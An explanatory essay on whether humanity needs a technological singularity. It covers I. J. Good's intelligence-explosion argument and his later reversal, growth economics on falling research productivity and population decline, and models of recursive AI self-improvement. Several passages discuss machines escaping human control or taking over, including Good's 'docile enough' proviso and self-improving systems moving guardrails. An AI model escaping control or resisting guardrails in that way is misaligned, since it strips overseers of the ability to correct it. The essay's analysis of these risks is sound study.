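# Does humanity need a technological singularity? The arguments for and against

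## The claim that only a singularity can save humanity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast and too deep for people to predict or steer. Most accounts start with machines that can design better machines, so that each generation speeds up the next. The debate is usually about whether this could happen and whether people would survive it, but some writers argue that humanity needs a singularity to survive. They think humanity faces problems beyond its own intelligence, which only machines far cleverer than people can solve in time.

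The claim goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good finished the first draft in April 1963, in the middle of the Cold War, and based it on talks he had given in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and in January 1963. Twenty years earlier he had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where early computing machines helped read German military messages.

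The film-maker James Barrat connects these facts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI. He suggests that Good saw a world beset by the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, remembered that machines had helped against one mortal threat, and concluded that better-thinking machines were the way to escape the next. This is Barrat's reconstruction, and he grants that Good's time at Bletchley did not lead directly to the paper. Good himself said in a 1996 interview that his study of artificial neural networks had moved him to write it.

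Good gave little support for his opening sentence, which said that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But in the same sentence he remarked that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm instead of good, and in the next he raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant.

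### Good's explosion and his change of mind

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

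That proviso is important because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, rather than work it out for themselves. This creates a circular problem, since the machine must already be docile before anyone can trust its advice on keeping it docile. Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often drop the proviso, along with the opening sentence about survival.

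In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Science would then advance far faster than it ever had, with giant strides in medicine every month. The machines could also give political and economic advice, which would be needed because eliminating disease would lead to overpopulation, and cheap robots doing low-grade work would lead to unemployment.

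In 1962, Good wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development would lie in "specially bred men and women". He thought there was probably no such ceiling. Still, he had named an alternative, unattractive as it now looks, and this fits poorly with his later statement that survival depends on a machine.

Good's dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and in the 1965 paper he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, and humanity survived. If "early" meant before 2000, the opening sentence was false. The worry behind it is harder to dismiss, because a civilisation can run a serious risk of nuclear war for decades and survive by luck.

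In 1998 Good took back his sentence about survival. The Computer Society of the IEEE gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, a copy of which his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave to Barrat. In it Good placed the sentence in the Cold War and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made people unable to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared them to lemmings.

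Good's view of rivalry between states had changed. In the 1962 essay he supposed that America and Russia might each build a machine, and that the two machines would meet at a "summit conference" and decide to connect themselves into one. He called this a possible route to world government. By 1998 he thought the same rivalry would make people lose control. This reversal didn't require him to doubt the intelligence explosion. He seems to have still expected powerful machines, but no longer believed that anyone would be able to manage them.

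### Three senses of "singularity"

Good never used the word "singularity". He called the process an intelligence explosion, a term still used for a feedback process in which machines design better machines, each generation improving on the last at a growing pace. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes an explosion that requires only better software from one that also requires better chip designs, and from one that requires faster chip production as well. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning a machine, or group of machines, that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task.

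John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for the effect of accelerating technical progress. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) tied the word to superhuman intelligence. He described the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which emphasizes the limits of prediction. He listed four ways to reach it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

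Vinge thought that the singularity would happen if it could, but he did not argue that humanity needs it. In his view, every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a ban would only let someone else gain it first. He counted human extinction among the possible results. He also objected to Good's picture, saying that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. In the world he imagined without a singularity, computer hardware would stop improving because people could not automate the design work. He thought this period would probably look like "a golden age" as well as an end of progress, and he did not describe a collapse.

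The inventor Ray Kurzweil envisions a longer process. In "The Six Epochs" (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he described a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this change to a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he puts the event at around 2045 and describes it as a merger in which people will extend their brains with cloud computing and multiply their computational power by millions. He explains there that "singularity" is a metaphor and that rates of change will not literally become infinite.

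These are different theses, and they can conflict. In a 2007 essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the singularity who later turned to warning about AI, sorted them into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He named Kurzweil, Vinge and Good among their advocates. The modest versions support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Extending a smooth curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that people can forecast a world run by superhuman minds, which the strong event-horizon view denies. It also assumes that those minds will not speed up the curve, which the strong explosion view denies.

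Good's sense of the term matters most to the question of rescue because it comes with a mechanism. An intelligence explosion would produce a problem-solver, perhaps quickly. Knowing that the future is unpredictable would be little help against a problem that will overwhelm humanity by a certain date.

### Needing AI and needing an explosion

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's main AI laboratory, told TIME that he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was on its way (Billy Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). "I think we need the cavalry today," he added. He gave the example of climate change. He did not expect people to act together quickly enough to do anything meaningful about it, and he saw no solution other than more technology, including new kinds of energy developed with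 the help of AI.

Hassabis leads a company that is building AI, which is one reason to treat his remark about the cavalry with some care. A more important reason is that he was talking about AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Neither is the same as an intelligence explosion. In the Perrigo interview, he treats self-improving systems as a danger and asks how people can put guardrails in place that such systems will not be able to move. Someone could agree fully with his remark and still hope that nothing like Good's explosion ever happens.

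Many of the quotations cited for the stronger claim have this gap. Elon Musk's remark that only AI and robotics can deal with the US national debt is about productivity. In xraymike79's thread about the collapse of civilisation on The Philosophy Forum, one contributor made the strong claim, perhaps half in jest, that "only a singularity" can save us. Another wrote "We need a non-human intelligence", which could mean something much weaker. A third called AI mankind's last hope but doubted that there was time for it to escape the control of the very rich. That position is coherent, because a rescue may be necessary and still not arrive.

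Clear statements that the explosion itself is needed are rarer. The best example is early. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and that people had to "outrace" it by building a "seed AI". This program would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself repeatedly until it was more intelligent than any. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. By 2001 the plan carried a notice that much of it was obsolete, and by 2010 no seed AI of that kind had appeared and no nanotechnological war had occurred.

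Yudkowsky's emphasis then shifted as Good's had. In November 1996 he had announced a web page with the motto "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the aim of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Two of the people who stated the case for needing a singularity most plainly thus came to see it chiefly as a source of danger, though their changes of mind prove nothing by themselves.

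### Necessary, sufficient, helpful, desirable

Much confusion comes from using "necessary", "sufficient", "helpful" and "desirable" interchangeably. Suppose a woman locks herself out of her flat with a pan on the stove. A locksmith is *necessary* if she has no other way to get in before the kitchen burns, such as a neighbour's spare key or an open window. He is *sufficient* if calling him is enough, which depends on how soon he arrives and whether he can open the lock. He is *helpful* if he improves her chances at all, even if a neighbour is already looking for a spare key. Whether he is *desirable* depends on everything else that comes with him, including his bill and the risk that he copies the key and returns to rob her.

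Almost any combination of the four is possible. If the neighbour has a key, the locksmith may be sufficient but not necessary. If the fire has already taken hold, he may be necessary but come too late. The early advocates' own label was about desirability. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. A person can hold that view and still think humanity would do perfectly well without such intelligence.

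The necessity claim is much stronger. It holds that humanity *cannot* avoid serious decline or extinction without a singularity. Decline here means that humanity's ability to solve its problems suffers a lasting fall or permanently stops growing. Examples are stalled innovation, a shrinking population and a rising danger of catastrophe. This definition includes even Vinge's comfortable golden age, if progress ends permanently.

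### The argument in six premises

Nobody in this literature sets the argument out in full. To get from the present state of the world to the conclusion that people ought to bring about a singularity, it needs something like the following:

1. Serious decline is under way or coming.
2. People with ordinary tools and institutions cannot reverse it in time.
3. An intelligence explosion can happen in time. A rescue that arrives after the damage is permanent does not count.
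4. The products of the explosion would solve the problems. They would have to be able to do it, and people would have to be able to put the solutions into practice.
5. Nothing less would do. The lesser options include AI of the kind already in use, and "tool AI", meaning systems that answer questions or carry out bounded tasks without pursuing goals of their own over long periods.
6. Building superintelligence is less dangerous than going without it. This compares a one-off danger at the time of building and release (transition risk) with a danger that accumulates for every year without superintelligence, a comparison that the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up in a 2026 paper.

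If the claims about decline, the limits of human effort and the lack of lesser remedies are true, a singularity is necessary. It would rescue humanity only if an intelligence explosion can come in time and its products would work, and pursuing it would be wise only if the comparison of dangers also favours it. Good's reversal shows how much can depend on that comparison alone, since he could change his prediction from survival to extinction without changing his account of the explosion.

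An argument with this many steps is also weaker than any one of them. Someone who gives each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all six together only about a 26% chance, or about 53% if each gets 90%. This does not refute the argument, and even a modest chance that it is right might matter a great deal. But a persuasive case for one premise, such as a frightening account of climate change or an impressive record of AI progress, is far from enough to establish the conclusion.

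The premises also depend on one another. The worse the decline, and the surer we can be that it is coming, the easier it is to defend taking a risk to escape it. Almost any chance of a good outcome would look attractive if the alternative to superintelligence were certain extinction, but many people would reasonably decline the gamble if the alternative were Vinge's golden age without further progress.

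## How human decline could outrun human problem-solving

According to the first two premises, humanity is heading for a decline it cannot reverse by ordinary means. Most writers who agree point to particular threats, such as climate change or war. Growth economists have a more exact version of the argument, in which the rate at which people come up with new ideas could slow. This version rests on a formula simple enough to check by hand.

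### The ideas equation

In growth economics, "technology" means everything people know about turning labour and materials into things they want, from vaccines to assembly lines. The ideas equation ties its growth to the number of people looking for new ideas:

growth rate of A = α · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 3/4, they find only about 1.7 times as many, because some duplicate others' work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 0, they get no harder. If β is 3 and λ is 1, each time technology doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to maintain the same percentage growth.

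Ideas matter to growth because any number of people can use one at once. A second car factory needs its own workers and machines but can reuse the first factory's designs, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains in its account of the economist Paul Romer's work. In Romer's 1990 model, new ideas don't get harder to find as knowledge grows (β is in effect zero), so a constant number of researchers produces steady exponential growth forever.

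When β is above zero, technology can grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Suppose technology grows at 1% a year, with β at 3 and λ at 1. The number of researchers must then rise by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. If the number of researchers stayed constant, technology would keep improving without limit, but more and more slowly. It would improve by 59% over the first century and take about 230 years to double, compared with 70 years at a steady 1%.

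### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence that β is well above zero comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

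Computer chips are their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, which is growth of about 35% a year. From 1971 to 2014, the effective number of researchers behind that pace rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Farming is similar. Average yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort to raise them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

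Research effort across the US economy has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity, or growth per researcher, has therefore fallen 41-fold. That is about 5% a year, the figure that *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, takes from Bloom and colleagues. Technology kept improving throughout because the country kept adding researchers.

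Researchers agree that this ratio fell but disagree about why. Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth in output, which assumes that better ideas reliably raise output. If plant breeders keep developing better seeds but farmers don't buy them because they are wary of the risk, yields will stall and the breeders will wrongly look unproductive.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two steps by counting patents, linking US patents to census records of all private employers from 1977 to 2021. Across all firms, patents per dollar of research spending rose, and so did "breakthrough" patents, which differ in wording from earlier patents and resemble later ones. For a given firm, a 1% increase in research spending went with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. Firms whose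 stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken, but the growth left over after accounting for patents did.

If that is right, the bottleneck comes after invention. Asterisk attributes it to markets, citing evidence that the most productive firms have stopped gaining ground on their less productive rivals. It doesn't identify the cause, but suggests market power, regulation or poor financing. Whatever the cause, a machine that produced more inventions would add to those the economy already fails to use.

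The patent evidence has limits, though. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and be getting scarcer. Much of basic science is unpatented. Their data also begin in 1977 and cover only a threefold rise in research spending, so they cannot establish what happened during the much larger expansion since the 1930s.

Another explanation for the fall in research productivity is a change in who becomes a researcher. When research was a small profession, it attracted people with an unusual gift for it, but as it grew it took in less gifted people. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates from earnings data that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially for this reason, and attributes a large part of the fall in productivity to this change. That part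 of the decline would stop once the profession stopped expanding.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. When technology stands at 100, growth of 1% means adding one unit, and at 200 it means adding two. Researchers who add one unit every year are doing as well as ever in absolute terms, but their measured productivity falls. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't help anyone who hopes for exponential growth, which requires ever larger additions.

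*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures the quantity of progress. Other researchers study whether new work displaces what came before. They count a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it and no longer cite its predecessors. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the trend, most of which report a decline. The decline also appears in measures that don't use citations, including those based on the text of patents, the design of cars and phones, and Japanese woodblock prints.

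Three of the inventory's five authors wrote the 2023 paper that made the finding famous, and they are defending it against critics who think it is an artefact of how databases record references. The entry that may be most informative covers 41 million papers. The disruptive share fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers held steady, although far more people were publishing far more papers. Some fields became more disruptive, including AI research after 2014 and fetal surgery.

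Long-run history offers the most hopeful evidence. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people get better at finding them. Growth has sped up over the long run, which suggests that the second effect is usually stronger. But the population also grew over that period. Population growth can hide a large β for centuries, and the population may soon start to shrink.

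### When the researchers run out

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens to the ideas equation when population falls. In his model everyone both works and has ideas, so the population stands in for the researchers. Let their number fall at a steady rate η (eta). There are then fewer people searching each year, and the search is harder. The yearly gains shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, and technology levels off at

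(1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

times today's level, where g is today's growth rate. Take λ = 1, β = 3, and both g and η at 1% a year. The bracket comes to 1 + 3 = 4, and its cube root is about 1.59. Technology therefore never rises more than about 59% above where it is now. A *constant* workforce would reach that level in a century and carry on.

Technology approaches the ceiling gradually. On these numbers it is 30% above today's level after 50 years and 43% above after 100, by which time the population has fallen to 37% of its starting size. Technology gets halfway to the ceiling in about 49 years. (Jones gives half-lives of 85 to 133 years, but these match a population falling by 0.5% a year, not the 1% he uses for the ceiling.) With his other values, λ = 3/4 and β = 2, the ceiling is about 90% above today's level. Even if ideas got no harder to find, technology would stop at 2.7 times its present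 level.

Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which knowledge and incomes stagnate as the population gradually vanishes. Incomes settle above today's level, so growth stops permanently but the people still alive are fairly comfortable. The outcome would be worse if a small population also lost knowledge. Jones mentions Tasmania, where people lost technologies over thousands of years, although the economist Michael Kremer, who used the example, thought such losses had limited importance for the world as a whole.

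Jones also let families in the model choose how many children to have, then asked what a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would do. If society adopts the planner's policy early, population and incomes both grow forever. If it waits until technology is growing by less than about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the empty planet, because by then an extra person's ideas add too little to justify raising more children. With the numbers above, growth would not slow that much until nearly 120 years after the population began to fall.

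### How fast will the population fall?

World population has not begun to fall. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put global fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. The UN counted 63 countries and areas where population had already peaked, including China, Germany, Japan and Russia. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that in the UN's central projection, world population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100.

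The decline would start slowly, at well under 0.1% a year. If it never exceeded 0.1% a year, Jones's formula would put the ceiling on technology at more than three times today's level.

The UN's figures may be too high, however. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes an August 2026 paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick calculate from recent birth registrations that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19. They put replacement at about 2.20, since mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries, and admit that a gap of 0.01 is within measurement error. Their case rests more on the trend. Fertility is falling in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied, and has reached 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia, neither of which is rich. If current trends continue, they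 expect world population to peak at about nine billion around 2056. The UN has itself cut its projection for 2100 from 11.2 billion to 10.2 billion in less than a decade.

The cause of falling births is much less clear. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they add that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1. No known mechanism would make fertility settle at replacement, though many people assume it will.

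Kuruc (2026), in *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, doubts that population decline would help the planet much, although some people welcome it for that reason. Clean energy and carbon capture have high fixed costs, and a smaller economy has to spend a larger share of its income on them.

### More researchers from the same number of people

Jones assumes in his formula that the number of researchers falls with the population, but it need not, because only a small fraction of people do research and that fraction can rise. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes another of his abstracts on the prospect of "finding new Einsteins" among people kept out of research by poverty in China and India or by barriers against women.

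*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. In Jones's formula, quadrupling the number of inventors and then letting it shrink by 1% a year, as before, raises the ceiling on technology from 1.59 to about 2.35 times today's level but does not remove it.

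Better education has the same limit, because a country can make the shift to sending most of its young people to university only once. By an accounting exercise that For Our Posterity also quotes, temporary changes of this kind supplied about 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual US growth since the 1950s. In this sense, growth over the past half-century drew down a stock of untapped talent. Much of the world still has such a stock, and it could last for generations.

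Fertility policy is the only one of these remedies that removes the ceiling. In the model, growth continues without limit once the population stops shrinking, whatever its size, so a steady population of four billion would be enough. But governments have had little success so far. South Korea spent heavily on encouraging births for well over a decade, and its fertility rate still fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023.

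The strongest counterargument is that a serious slowdown would be far off. Even on the early projection, world population keeps growing for another 30 years, and the serious slowdown in Jones's model takes decades more. People have rarely predicted birth rates correctly a century ahead. Jones says his results are not a forecast and names several things that could overturn them, such as the growth of groups with large families, or automation that does the work of missing researchers.

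### Complexity and ingenuity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, soldiers and layers of administration. Each addition takes energy and labour. The early ones bring large benefits because people try the easy, effective solutions first, but later ones bring less and less. Eventually a society uses most of its surplus just to maintain itself, and it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

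Rome is Tainter's main example. Its early conquests were so profitable that the Romans stopped taxing their own citizens in Italy after seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC. Later emperors had long frontiers to defend and no rich neighbours left to plunder. They debased the silver coinage, which was nearly pure under Augustus but contained only a few per cent silver by the late 260s. They then raised taxes to a level that Tainter thinks drove peasants off the land.

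Tainter's argument resembles the ideas equation, with administration in place of research, and he has connected the two himself. In 2010 he, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo reported that patents per inventor in the United States had fallen by about a fifth since the 1970s. But Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar rose over much the same period. Teams of inventors had grown larger, which lowers patents per inventor, so the trend depends a good deal on whether patents are counted per inventor or per dollar.

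Historians have disputed the Roman case. Peter Heather, in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), gives more weight to outside pressure and cites archaeological evidence that the countryside in many provinces was thriving in the fourth century, when Tainter's account implies it was exhausted. A more general objection is that nobody has a good measure of a society's complexity or of the return on it, so it is hard to distinguish a society near its limit from one in temporary decline. Tainter also describes how the Byzantine Empire escaped collapse after losing its richest provinces in the seventh century. It cut back its administration, settled its soldiers on the land, and lasted another eight hundred years. Falling returns to complexity are a reason to simplify, and people have done so without the help of superhuman intelligence.

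Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, came closer to claiming that humanity's problems exceed its abilities. In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), he defined ingenuity as ideas that people can apply to practical problems, and argued that the need for it was rising faster than the supply. The need rises as people build denser, faster and more tightly connected systems, in which failures spread further and leave less time to respond. The supply depends on research and on what he called social ingenuity, the ability to create institutions that work. Interest groups can block such institutions even when everybody knows what to do.

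He opens with United Airlines Flight 232, which lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa in 1989. The crew, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, which they had not been trained to do, and reached a runway in Sioux City. The aircraft broke up on landing, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The crash illustrates how people can need more ingenuity than they have time to supply, but also how much they can improvise.

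The theory is hard to test because ingenuity has no unit. An observer can identify a gap after a failure, but nobody can measure the need for ingenuity and its supply separately and show that need is outgrowing supply. Supply also responds to need. The economist Julian Simon argued for decades that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices give people a financial reason to find substitutes. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper ten years later, and he won. Luck played a part, since Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900.

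Prices don't help with problems that have no market, such as damage to the atmosphere, so Homer-Dixon's worry is strongest there. Yet governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, only 13 years after chemists first described the danger, and the layer is now recovering. The response to climate change has gone much worse. Scientists understood the chemistry at least as well, but fossil fuels were far harder to replace than refrigerants and many more people stood to lose, so the shortage was mostly of social ingenuity.

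### Are people getting worse at thinking?

People's ability to solve problems may also be declining. For most of the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries, a trend known as the Flynn effect. In several rich countries, scores have since fallen.

In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the intelligence test scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. The scores came from tests for military service, which nearly all young men took. Average scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s, then fell for those born later, at a rate that would amount to several points over a generation.

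Bratsberg and Rogeberg then compared brothers, and could recover the rise, the turning point and the fall entirely from differences between brothers with the same parents. If scores were falling because less able parents were having more children, or because immigration had changed the mix of families, the fall would appear between families but not between brothers. The result counts heavily against a genetic explanation and in favour of an environmental cause that changed over time, such as schooling or how young people spend their leisure. The method cannot identify which, and the study covers only men in one country. But people may be able to undo an environmental cause.

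Scores on other tests have also fallen recently. In the OECD's PISA study of 15-year-olds, average scores in rich countries fell by almost 15 points in mathematics and 10 in reading between 2018 and 2022, a period that included pandemic school closures. In the OECD's 2023 survey of adult skills, literacy had improved over about a decade in only two countries, Finland and Denmark, and had fallen in 11. Numeracy results were better. These declines mostly began before chatbots existed, though reliance on AI might weaken such skills further.

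It is unclear how much any of this affects the supply of solutions. Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon (2023) found that American adults' scores for verbal and matrix reasoning fell between 2006 and 2018, while their scores for mentally rotating shapes rose. These averages are also weak evidence about the small group of people who do research, which has kept growing. Falling literacy may do more harm through politics, if it makes voters easier to mislead, but that is a guess.

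### The record so far

People have solved a great many problems over the past two centuries, which counts against all these worries. In 1800 more than 40% of children died before the age of five, and today fewer than 4% do. Global life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data. More than 40% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, by the World Bank's current line of three dollars a day, and about 10% do today. Vaccination eradicated smallpox. Floods, droughts and other natural disasters killed several hundred thousand people in an average year of the 1920s and kill a fraction of that number now, although the population has roughly quadrupled.

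People made the later part of this progress while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, according to Bloom and colleagues. This was possible because the number of researchers grew and because much of the gain came from spreading existing ideas. A village can get clean water for the first time without a new discovery. Even if technology stopped advancing tomorrow, poor countries could keep getting healthier and richer for decades by adopting what already exists.

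However, averages of health and income are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, but that is still enough to undo most of humanity's other gains within hours.

### Which declines need more than human help?

Growth per researcher and births have measurably fallen, as have some test scores in some countries. The world population is projected to shrink, and probably will if fertility keeps falling as it has. The technological ceiling is more speculative, since it combines that projection with a model whose key number, β, is disputed. Tainter's and Homer-Dixon's theories remain conjectures about whole societies, and it is hard to say what evidence would refute them.

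Premise 1 has reasonable support if "decline" means slower progress, but much less if it means collapse. Premise 2 is weaker. If markets are failing to use good ideas, the remedy is better markets. If the environment lowered test scores, changing it could raise them. Fertility is the hardest case, because nobody has shown how to bring it back to replacement level and keep it there. But a few decades of trying without success don't show that it will be impossible within a century.

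Even if fertility never recovers, the ideas equation gives no reason to want a superhuman mind in particular. The shortage in Jones's model is in L, the number of researchers, and machines that did the work of ordinary human researchers would fill it. The argument for a superhuman mind applies better to dangers that could strike before a slow remedy takes effect, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague, where the cumulative chance of disaster grows every year.

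## How an intelligence explosion would work

If machines could do the work of ordinary researchers, their supply would depend on how many computer chips exist and how much work the software gets out of each one. When these machines did research on AI software, this year's discoveries would add to next year's supply of researchers. Adding people to the ideas equation cannot create this feedback. Good's intelligence explosion would happen if the feedback were strong enough to speed itself up.

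### Once round the loop

An intelligence explosion could start at a company with a fixed stock of chips and an AI that can do everything its researchers do. Copies of the AI look for better algorithms, better training data and better ways of using a trained model. The company uses the ideas that work to train a new model, which takes about three months, according to *Three types of intelligence explosion*. Each copy of the new model may need less computing power, so the company can run more copies on the same chips, or each copy may think faster or better. The new copies then start the next round of research.

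The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term both for an AI that improves its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system. A weak version of the loop already exists. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, AI companies report that AI speeds up their research. But as long as people do some of the steps, they limit how fast the loop can run.

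Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the moment when AI has taken over all of the research. They suppose that it replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The copies would do 900 times as much thinking, but progress would speed up by less than that because they would duplicate one another's work and share the same chips for their experiments. In a simple version of the model, having 30 copies speeds up research by a factor of 2.8 and faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, or about 15 together. Speed helps more because a fast researcher doesn't duplicate her own work. Their central estimate is a more cautious factor of eight, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easier improvements.

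This jump happens only once, and progress could slow down again afterwards. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library and presumably saved Xerox's own engineers some time designing the next model, but this feedback loop died out almost at once.

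### Speeding up, holding steady or slowing down

The ideas equation shows what separates an explosion from a photocopier. Put the quality of AI software, S, in place of the level of technology. With a fixed stock of chips and no human researchers, the effective number of researchers is proportional to S as well, since software twice as good does the work of twice as many. The equation becomes

growth rate of S = c · S^λ · S^(−β) = c · S^(λ−β)

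where c is a constant that sets the starting speed. As before, λ measures how much extra researchers add and β how much harder new ideas become to find. Every improvement in software therefore has two opposite effects: it supplies more researchers, and it leaves them with harder problems. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and progress speeds up. If λ = 1, β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a little over four months, the third takes three, and the tenth takes about eight days. The ten doublings take about 20 months and make the software about a thousand times better.

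If λ and β are equal, the effects cancel and every doubling takes six months. This is ordinary exponential growth, and the thousandfold improvement takes five years.

If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. The tenth takes more than three years, and the thousandfold improvement takes about 15. The software still improves without limit, as technology does with a constant number of human researchers, but too slowly to count as an explosion.

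With λ = 1 and β = 3, the values used for the whole economy in the last section, each doubling would take four times as long as the one before. Good's argument therefore works only if ideas get harder to find much more slowly in AI software than they do elsewhere.

The bare equation also leaves out experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't supply more chips. Davidson and Houlden therefore make research depend on both thinking and computing power. If θ is the weight they give to thinking, each doubling of software takes 2^(β−θλ) times as long as the last. With thinking and computing power weighted equally (θ = ½), the earlier example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, grows steadily instead of speeding up. Davidson and Houlden combine θ, λ and β into one number, r = θλ/β, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.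 Progress speeds up only if r is above 1.

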